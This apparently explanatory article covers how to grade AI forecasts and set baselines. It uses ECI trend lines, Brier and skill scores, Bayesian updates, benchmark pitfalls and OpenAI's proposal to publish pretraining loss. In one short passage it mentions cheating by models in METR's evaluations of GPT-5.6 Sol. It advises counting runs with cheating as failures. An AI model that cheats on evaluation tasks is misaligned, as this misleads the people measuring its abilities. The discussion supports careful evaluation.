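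Surveys of larger groups show the same mixture of overestimates and underestimates. Respondents to the AI 2025 forecasting survey expected a top score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of that year, but the actual figure was 81%. They also expected the leading AI companies to earn about half as much as they did. Whether these forecasters look too bullish or too bearish therefore depends on which question is graded. Short-range questions like these can be graded quickly, but the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median of 2050 for AGI, which can't be graded for decades unless AGI comes much sooner.

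The State of AI Report has the longest record. Since 2018, it has made predictions for the following twelve months. It has graded 69 of them so far, counting 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. Its success rate is 48% if only full hits count, and 57% with half credit for the partly right ones.

Partial credit matters a good deal in individual years. The predictions from 2025 produced two hits, five partial hits and three misses, so their score is 20% if partial hits count for nothing and 45% if each counts as half. The report's own team grades the predictions. It publishes a reason for every verdict, so readers can disagree, and it advises them to treat the partial hits with suspicion.

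Many of the team's missed predictions were wrong mainly about timing. In 2023 it predicted that some group would spend over $1 billion on training a single model within a year, but this happened later. In an analysis of predictions up to 2024, the team had done best on AI companies' products and behaviour (75% with half credit) and worst on investment and geopolitics (38% each). The investment and geopolitics scores are based on four predictions each, so one different result would change either score considerably.

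A hit rate also can't show whether a forecaster was overconfident unless the predictions came with probabilities. A 48% success rate would be excellent for events that each had a 20% chance and poor for events that the forecaster considered nearly certain. The State of AI Report plausibly argues that most of its predictions are about unusual events, but nobody can calculate how unusual they are. When the team grades its prediction of "AGI 2027", which it left undefined, it will also have to decide what would count as correct.

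Metaculus avoids self-grading and collects probabilities, but neither of its two questions about when general AI will arrive has resolved. Until they do, people tend to judge the forecasts by how they move, which is easy to misread. Suppose someone thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time in the ten years from 2027 to 2036. Her median is the end of 2031. If 2027 passes without AGI and she learns nothing else, her median moves to the middle of 2032. A consistent forecaster in her situation would therefore move the date six months later each year. If the date moves earlier, forecasters have seen something they didn't expect or have changed their reading of the question.

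Someone with no connection to the AI Futures Project runs a tracker of 53 predictions from *AI 2027*. This removes the problem of authors grading their own work, but the grading still requires many judgements. In the tracker's published tally, 27 predictions were confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track, four were behind, 13 were "emerging", and nine could not be tested yet. The 27 that had gone well were 51% of all predictions, or 87% of the 31 with a clear status. The tracker gives a vague prediction about politics the same weight as a measurable one about coding, so neither percentage is much help in estimating when AI will automate research.

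The forecasts made in November will be easier to grade, though a wrong date alone won't discredit anyone. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI #194* that events should happen later than a well-calibrated forecaster's median half the time. Suppose one person gives a 50% chance that AI can automate all white-collar work before 2028 and another gives 5%. If no such system exists by then, the result favours the second person by about two to one, because they gave that outcome a probability of 95% and the first gave it 50%. If the system does exist, the result favours the first by ten to one.

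## How to set a baseline and judge a new release against it

A new model is surprising only relative to what someone expected, and people can easily misremember expectations they never wrote down. The AI Futures Project could tell that METR's November estimate was a surprise because such a result had less than a 4% chance under its own forecasting model. A baseline prediction lets anyone make this comparison. It is a forecast that follows a simple rule and has a date and an error range, all of which the forecaster sets before seeing the result.

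### Three kinds of baseline

The simplest baseline is to predict that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) will not change. This is hard to beat over a few weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the ECI's top model has changed 17 times since February 2024 and that the median leader stayed on top for about seven weeks. A forecast that each new leader would last at least seven weeks would therefore have been right about half the time.

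The error range can come from the size of past changes. Epoch AI lists 13 reasoning models that each beat the previous record by 0.3 to 6.0 points, with a median of 2.2. Two releases close together usually differ even less. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports that Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, eight days after Gemini 4 Carbon. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, found only a small gain on its index.

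Over a year, a continued trend is a better baseline. The forecaster fits a straight line to past records and extends it to the date in question. The line will miss because individual models fall above or below it and because its slope is uncertain, which matters more the further ahead the line extends. To allow for both, Epoch AI recalculates the scores 500 times from resampled data, fits a line to each set, adds the usual scatter of models around the line, and reports the range that contains the middle 90% of the results.

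A trend line can't give a date for AGI, because nobody knows what score AGI would have. In a 2021 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson instead used a reference class, a set of comparable past efforts. He deliberately ignored what current AI systems could do. He asked how often people succeed at things like an ambitious technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build, or the proof of a famous conjecture, and how much decades of failure should lower the estimate. If the chance of success in the first year of trying was 1/N, and n years have passed without success, the chance in the next year is

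1 / (N + n).

Suppose N is 300 and serious work on AGI began in 1956. After 70 years without success, the chance for the next year is 1/370, or about 0.3%. It would be about 0.6% if N were 100 and 0.1% if N were 1,000. Davidson also counted attempts by the number of researchers and the amount of computing power. Both have grown quickly, so the coming years count as many more attempts than the same number of years in the 1960s. His central estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18%. Spread evenly over the 16 years to 2036, 8% is about 0.5% a year.

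### GPT-6 Astra on the ECI

Suppose that on 7 August 2025, the day OpenAI released GPT-5, a forecaster wanted to predict the best ECI score on 3 September 2026, just under 13 months later. GPT-5 scored 150.0. The leading model in March 2023, GPT-4, scored 126.2, so the best score had risen by about 10 points a year since then. Measured from April 2024, when GPT-4 Turbo led with 127.6, it had risen by about 17 points a year. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra, which scored 167.

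| Baseline | Points a year | Prediction | GPT-6 Astra's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | 150 | 17 above |
| Trend since March 2023 | 10 | 161 | 6 above |
| Trend among reasoning models since September 2024 | 14 | 165 | 2 above |
| Trend since April 2024 | 17 | 168 | 1 below |

Astra was more than seven months early by the trend since March 2023, but very slightly late by the trend since April 2024. Six ECI points correspond to benchmark tasks more than twice as long, by the rule of thumb Naam used to convert points into time horizons.

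The slopes differ because of two unusual periods. In the year after GPT-4 came out, the best score rose by only 0.3 points, which lowers the slope since March 2023. Then between June and September 2024 the best score jumped by 6.6 points, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models. The slope since April 2024 includes this jump, so it is too steep for forecasting if reasoning was a one-time improvement. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration to April 2024, but Epoch's newer analysis leaves the jump out by starting a separate line with the first reasoning models that September.

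An error range makes these differences easier to judge. A line fitted to the six record-setting reasoning models from o1-mini to GPT-5 rises 14 points a year. It predicts a score of 165.4 for 3 September 2026, with a 90% range of about 160 to 171. Astra's score fell within that range, so it was unremarkable. If we had put a margin of the same size around the trend since March 2023, the range would have ended at 166, and Astra's score would have counted as a surprise because it was higher.

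That verdict depends on a one-point difference, and scores can move by almost that much without any change in the model. Epoch AI estimates all models and benchmarks together, so new results can shift the scores of old models. It has put Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0 in one edition and 153.1 in another. GPT-5's score can't shift because Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting GPT-5 at 150 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130. The calculations here also use Epoch AI's September 2026 estimates, which a forecaster in August 2025 could not have had.

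Epoch AI's own line allows a fairer test because it uses data from 1 September 2026, which includes every earlier record but nothing about GPT-6 Astra. For 3 September, it gives 165.3, with a 90% range of 162.0 to 170.8. GPT-6 Astra scored within that range, 1.7 points above the line and about six weeks ahead of it. The range is narrower than the one from August 2025 because the last record it uses is only three months old. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November, the same line gives 168.2, with a range of 164.6 to 174.3. A score anywhere from slightly below GPT-6 Astra's to seven points above it would therefore be consistent with the old trend.

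Forecasters also have to choose whose scores to follow. Anthropic's best public score rose from 146.9 in September 2025 to 162.5 in June 2026, a rate of 22 points a year. The best score from any company rose more slowly over the same period, at 18 points a year, because Anthropic started three points behind the leader. The best score from any company is the better measure of how fast AI is advancing. Studying how one company's research is changing requires that company's own scores, with an allowance for catching up to the leader.

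### Scoring a forecaster against the baseline

A probability forecast needs a score that takes the probability into account. The usual one is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. The outcome o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and the score for a forecast p is

(p − o)².

The forecaster's result is the average over all questions, and lower is better. Someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. Exaggerating or hedging an honest estimate makes the expected score worse. If the true chance of an event is q, a forecaster who says p can expect a score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when p equals q.

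A low Brier score doesn't always show skill, because some questions are easy. Suppose 20 questions ask whether various benchmark scores will rise over the next year, and 18 of them do. A baseline that answers 90% every time gets 0.09. A forecaster who answers 95% every time gets 0.0925, which is much better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%, but slightly worse than the baseline. Another forecaster, who knows something about which benchmarks will stall, gives 95% to the 18 that rise and 40% to the two that don't, and gets 0.018.

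The skill score makes this comparison explicit:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's score ÷ baseline's score).

The skill score is 1 for a perfect forecaster, 0 for one who only matches the baseline, and negative for one who does worse. Here the forecaster who always said 95% scores −0.03, and the one who picked out the stalled benchmarks scores 0.80. People who said in 2025 that AI would keep improving were right, but they have shown no forecasting skill, because extending the past trend in a straight line would have given the same answer.

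The same formula works for numerical predictions if the average error replaces the Brier score. Suppose someone had predicted in August 2025 that the best ECI score would be 164, three points too low. Her skill is 0.82 compared with no change, 0.50 compared with the trend since March 2023, and −2 compared with the trend since April 2024, which missed by one point. A forecaster who can choose the baseline afterwards can therefore look skilled with almost any prediction. A fair baseline is the best simple rule available when the forecast is made, named in advance. Even then, one release shows very little about a forecaster's skill, because a careless guess is sometimes close.

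### How far one release should change a belief

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that AI progress has become much faster than the old trend. A new model then gets a result that has a 50% chance in that faster world and a 4% chance otherwise. All three figures are illustrative. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of the faster world is

(0.10 × 0.50) ÷ (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.04) = 0.050 ÷ 0.086 ≈ 58%.

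Among 1,000 such situations, the result would occur 50 times in the faster world and 36 times in the ordinary world. The result therefore raises the probability of the faster world from 10% to 58% (50 of 86), but there is still a 42% probability of the ordinary world.

The update depends mostly on how likely the result was without any speed-up. If that chance was 10% instead of 4%, the probability of a speed-up falls from 58% to 36%. If it was 40%, the probability is only 12%, so a result well inside the baseline's range should hardly change the forecast. Forecasters can use the baseline's error range to estimate this chance. If they make the range too narrow, they will underestimate how often the old trend produces impressive models and overreact to them.

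Selecting results causes a similar problem. When a developer announces a model with scores on 20 benchmarks, commentators tend to discuss the most striking one. If each benchmark had a 4% chance of a surprising result and they were independent, the chance of at least one would be 56%. Treating that result as a 4% event greatly overstates how surprising it is, so it is best to choose the benchmark before the release.

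A second surprising release would raise the probability from 58% to about 95%, but only if the two results were independent. Two models from the same company often share a pretrained base, a harness and much of their training data, so the second result may add little evidence.

A forecaster can also use Bayes' rule to compare two baselines. Suppose they considered the trends since March 2023 and since April 2024 equally likely to continue, and errors follow a bell curve with a typical error of three points. Astra's 167 was then about seven times as likely under the steeper trend, which raises that trend's probability to nearly 90%. An even faster trend would have fitted worse. If the pace of the best public models had doubled in October 2025, as METR thinks Anthropic's own pace roughly has, the best score would have been about 178 by September 2026.

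### What to check before trusting a score

These calculations are valid only if the new score is comparable with the scores behind the baseline. It may not be, most often because the harness or computing budget differs. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 depending on the harness, a far bigger difference than most new models make. A fixed budget can also hide progress, because newer models tend to make better use of large budgets. McFadyen and colleagues recommend testing successive models over the same wide range of budgets and reporting the whole curve. They also warn that their scores are not comparable with published ones, because they used larger budgets and at most 100 tasks from each benchmark.

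It also matters who ran the test. TecAdmin's roundup of November's models relies on the companies' own benchmark figures and advises readers to treat them as claims. A company chooses which benchmarks to list and how to run them, even if it includes some unfavorable results. Anthropic's table, for example, includes a benchmark on which Gemini 4 Carbon beats Fable 5.2 by 53.9% to 51.4%.

Independent testers also have to choose how to score a release that sometimes relies on another model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passes some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, for safety reasons. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, this happened on about 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis' index, and Artificial Analysis counted the older model's answers as part of Fable 5's score. Another tester, Vals AI, published two sets of scores. A score that includes the older model's answers describes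 what a customer gets, but someone studying how fast models are improving would want to know what Fable 5 could do by itself.

A tester may change the benchmark between two releases. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* reports that, at release, GPT-6 Astra performed about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on Artificial Analysis' index. Within days, Artificial Analysis (2026) had updated the index, and Astra was four points ahead. Among other changes, the update stopped counting slow but correct code as a failure. The new version may well be better, but a trend that mixes scores from both versions will show progress that came from the scoring. Large revisions don't always change the results this much. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that its estimates for 14 models mostly stayed within the earlier error ranges after METR moved to a new task suite and new testing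 software in January.

Benchmark scores can be too low because questions are faulty, or too high because questions leaked into the training data. Epoch AI found errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, its benchmark of expert mathematics. Correcting them raised scores but left the ranking of models much the same, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. The errors therefore made little difference to which model was best, but a forecast of the best score can't be judged without knowing which version counts. Leaks are harder to find because developers rarely publish their training data, so private or previously unsolved questions are safer.

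Cheating can matter more than any of these, as METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol showed. A forecaster should decide beforehand whether to count runs with cheating as failures, and should treat a result as unresolved if it depends on how those runs are counted.

Ceiling effects appear when a test becomes too easy, and they can make a real acceleration look like a slowdown on an old benchmark. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* reports an attempt to measure how long a task Astra can do without writing out any reasoning. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, whereas GPT-5.5 had reached the ceiling on four. The curve used to estimate the horizon fits less well when so many results are near 100%, and METR found much the same with its older task suite.

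A model may also be released months after its developer finished it. At 14 ECI points a year, a two-month delay makes a model look 2.3 points worse against the trend, which is more than the gap between Astra and Epoch AI's line. Delays may become more common if companies hold models back for safety reasons. The trend in public releases would then flatten even if progress inside the companies continued at the same speed.

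### OpenAI's proposal to publish pretraining loss

Measuring a model before anyone builds a product from it can avoid some of these problems. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers publish how well their models predict text after pretraining. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives the figures as log-perplexity, the average error, or loss, that pretraining reduces.

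GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the newest models are below 0.8. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, GPT-3.5 had a perplexity of 2.7 and a model at 0.76 has a perplexity of 2.1. Pachocki says OpenAI had been giving its models open problems in mathematics for more than a year when a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results. He expects more new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be.

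He also wants developers to agree on limits, based partly on this number, that they would not cross until they had better ways to understand and monitor their models. He did not name a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) adds that neither the post nor TechCrunch's report on it mentions another developer agreeing to the idea.

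The measure is useful for forecasting because it doesn't depend on a harness, has no pass mark, and changes smoothly over several generations of models. A company could also publish it before a release, which would shorten the lag between what the company knows and what the public knows. The 2026 figures show a steep improvement. Pachocki attributes most of this to long-term research and investment in computing power, and a smaller part to automation, though he says AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of the most recent models.

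But a baseline built on this measure would have missed most of the recent progress. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Over the same period, OpenAI's ECI scores rose from 126 to 153. Most of that gain came from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, and neither necessarily improves the prediction of ordinary text. Pachocki accepts that the measure leaves out such advances. The measure can reveal a change in pretraining, but judging what a system can do requires other tests as well.

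Comparing models from different companies is difficult because the score is an average per token, and companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-byte passage equally well, each with a total loss of 200. If one company splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200, the losses per token are 0.80 and 1.00, so the second model looks much worse even though it is just as good. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes gives both models the same score, and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, has suggested reporting loss per byte. Microsoft could publish a directly comparable figure of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model only because it uses OpenAI's tokens and has access to OpenAI's test data.

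That test data comes from OpenAI's internal codebase, so the published numbers measure how well a model predicts OpenAI's own code. A model trained on more code of that kind would score better without being more capable in general. The dataset is also small, and Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape may be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible.

Nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach either, because some of what people write is unpredictable. If that floor were 0.30, the fall from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would have removed a quarter of the avoidable error. If it were 0.65, the same fall would have removed 58%. Near the floor, a change of 0.01 could matter a lot, so a forecaster can't extend the line and assume that equal drops in the score mean equal progress.

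Pachocki's link between scores and abilities is also weaker than it looks, because he describes the mathematical breakthrough after the fact. Mowshowitz replies that almost everything about these models was improving at the same time, so a lower loss need not have caused the breakthrough. A better test would be for OpenAI to state in advance which problems a model at 0.70 should solve. If that model solved them and an equally well-trained reasoning model at 0.76 could not, the measure would deserve much more trust.

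### A sample baseline for 2027

The following baseline uses one general index, one measure of long tasks, one measure of real work and one question about AGI. It leaves out pretraining loss because only one company has published its history, and that company's curve recently changed direction.

| Measure | No change | Baseline for 2027 | Range | How it resolves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best ECI score at the end of 2027 | Best score at the end of 2026 | 184 | 179 to 193 | Epoch AI's table on 31 January 2028, for models the public could use by 31 December 2027 |
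| Longest 50% time horizon measured by METR for a model released in 2027, divided by the longest for one released in 2026 | 1 | 10 | 3 to 17 | METR's central estimates on one task suite, with cheating counted as failure |
| Success of OpenAI's agents on its own research tasks of four to eight hours, October 2027 | 35% | 83% | 62% to 94% | OpenAI's published figure, if it uses the method of November 2026 |
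| AGI by the TED-AI definition during 2027 | No | 0.5% | 0.1% to 1.2% | A panel named in advance agrees that a system matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The ECI figure extends Epoch AI's line, which reaches 170 on 1 January 2027, by another 14 points, and its 90% range keeps widening at the same rate. The time-horizon figure depends on METR's latest doubling time continuing. Its range runs from the original rate of one doubling every seven months to METR's fastest estimate of one every 89 days. For OpenAI's agents, the odds of success grew 3.6-fold between March and October 2026, and the baseline continues that growth for another year, with a range from half to one and a half times that pace. Only the ECI range has a calculated probability, so the other two are rougher.

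The AGI row spreads Davidson's estimates for 2036 evenly over the years. It leaves out everything that has happened in AI since those estimates, so hardly anyone should accept it as a final answer, but it helps show how strong the evidence must be to support a higher forecast. Lifland and colleagues give AGI about an even chance of arriving before 2028. To get from 0.5% to an even chance, the evidence has to be roughly 200 times as likely if AGI is about to arrive as if it isn't.

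The forecaster should publish the baseline before 1 January 2027 and name someone else to grade it. If Epoch AI changes its scale, the grader should convert the scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is again at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The grader should void the question rather than guess what the figure would have been if METR has no reliable estimate because its tasks have become too easy, or if OpenAI stops publishing its success rates or changes its method.

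The ECI row could detect a large change in pace but not a small one. At 10 points a year from the start of 2027, the best score would reach 180, and at 17 it would reach 187. Both scores are inside the range. If the pace doubled to 28 points a year, the score would be about 198, well outside it. Even if all three numerical ranges had a 90% chance of being right and were independent, there would be a 27% chance that at least one missed and a 3% chance that two or more did. A single miss would therefore be a reason to go through the checks on that measure. Two misses in the same direction would be much better evidence that the trend had changed. But the same few models will determine all three results, so the chance of two misses without a change in trend would be higher than 3%.
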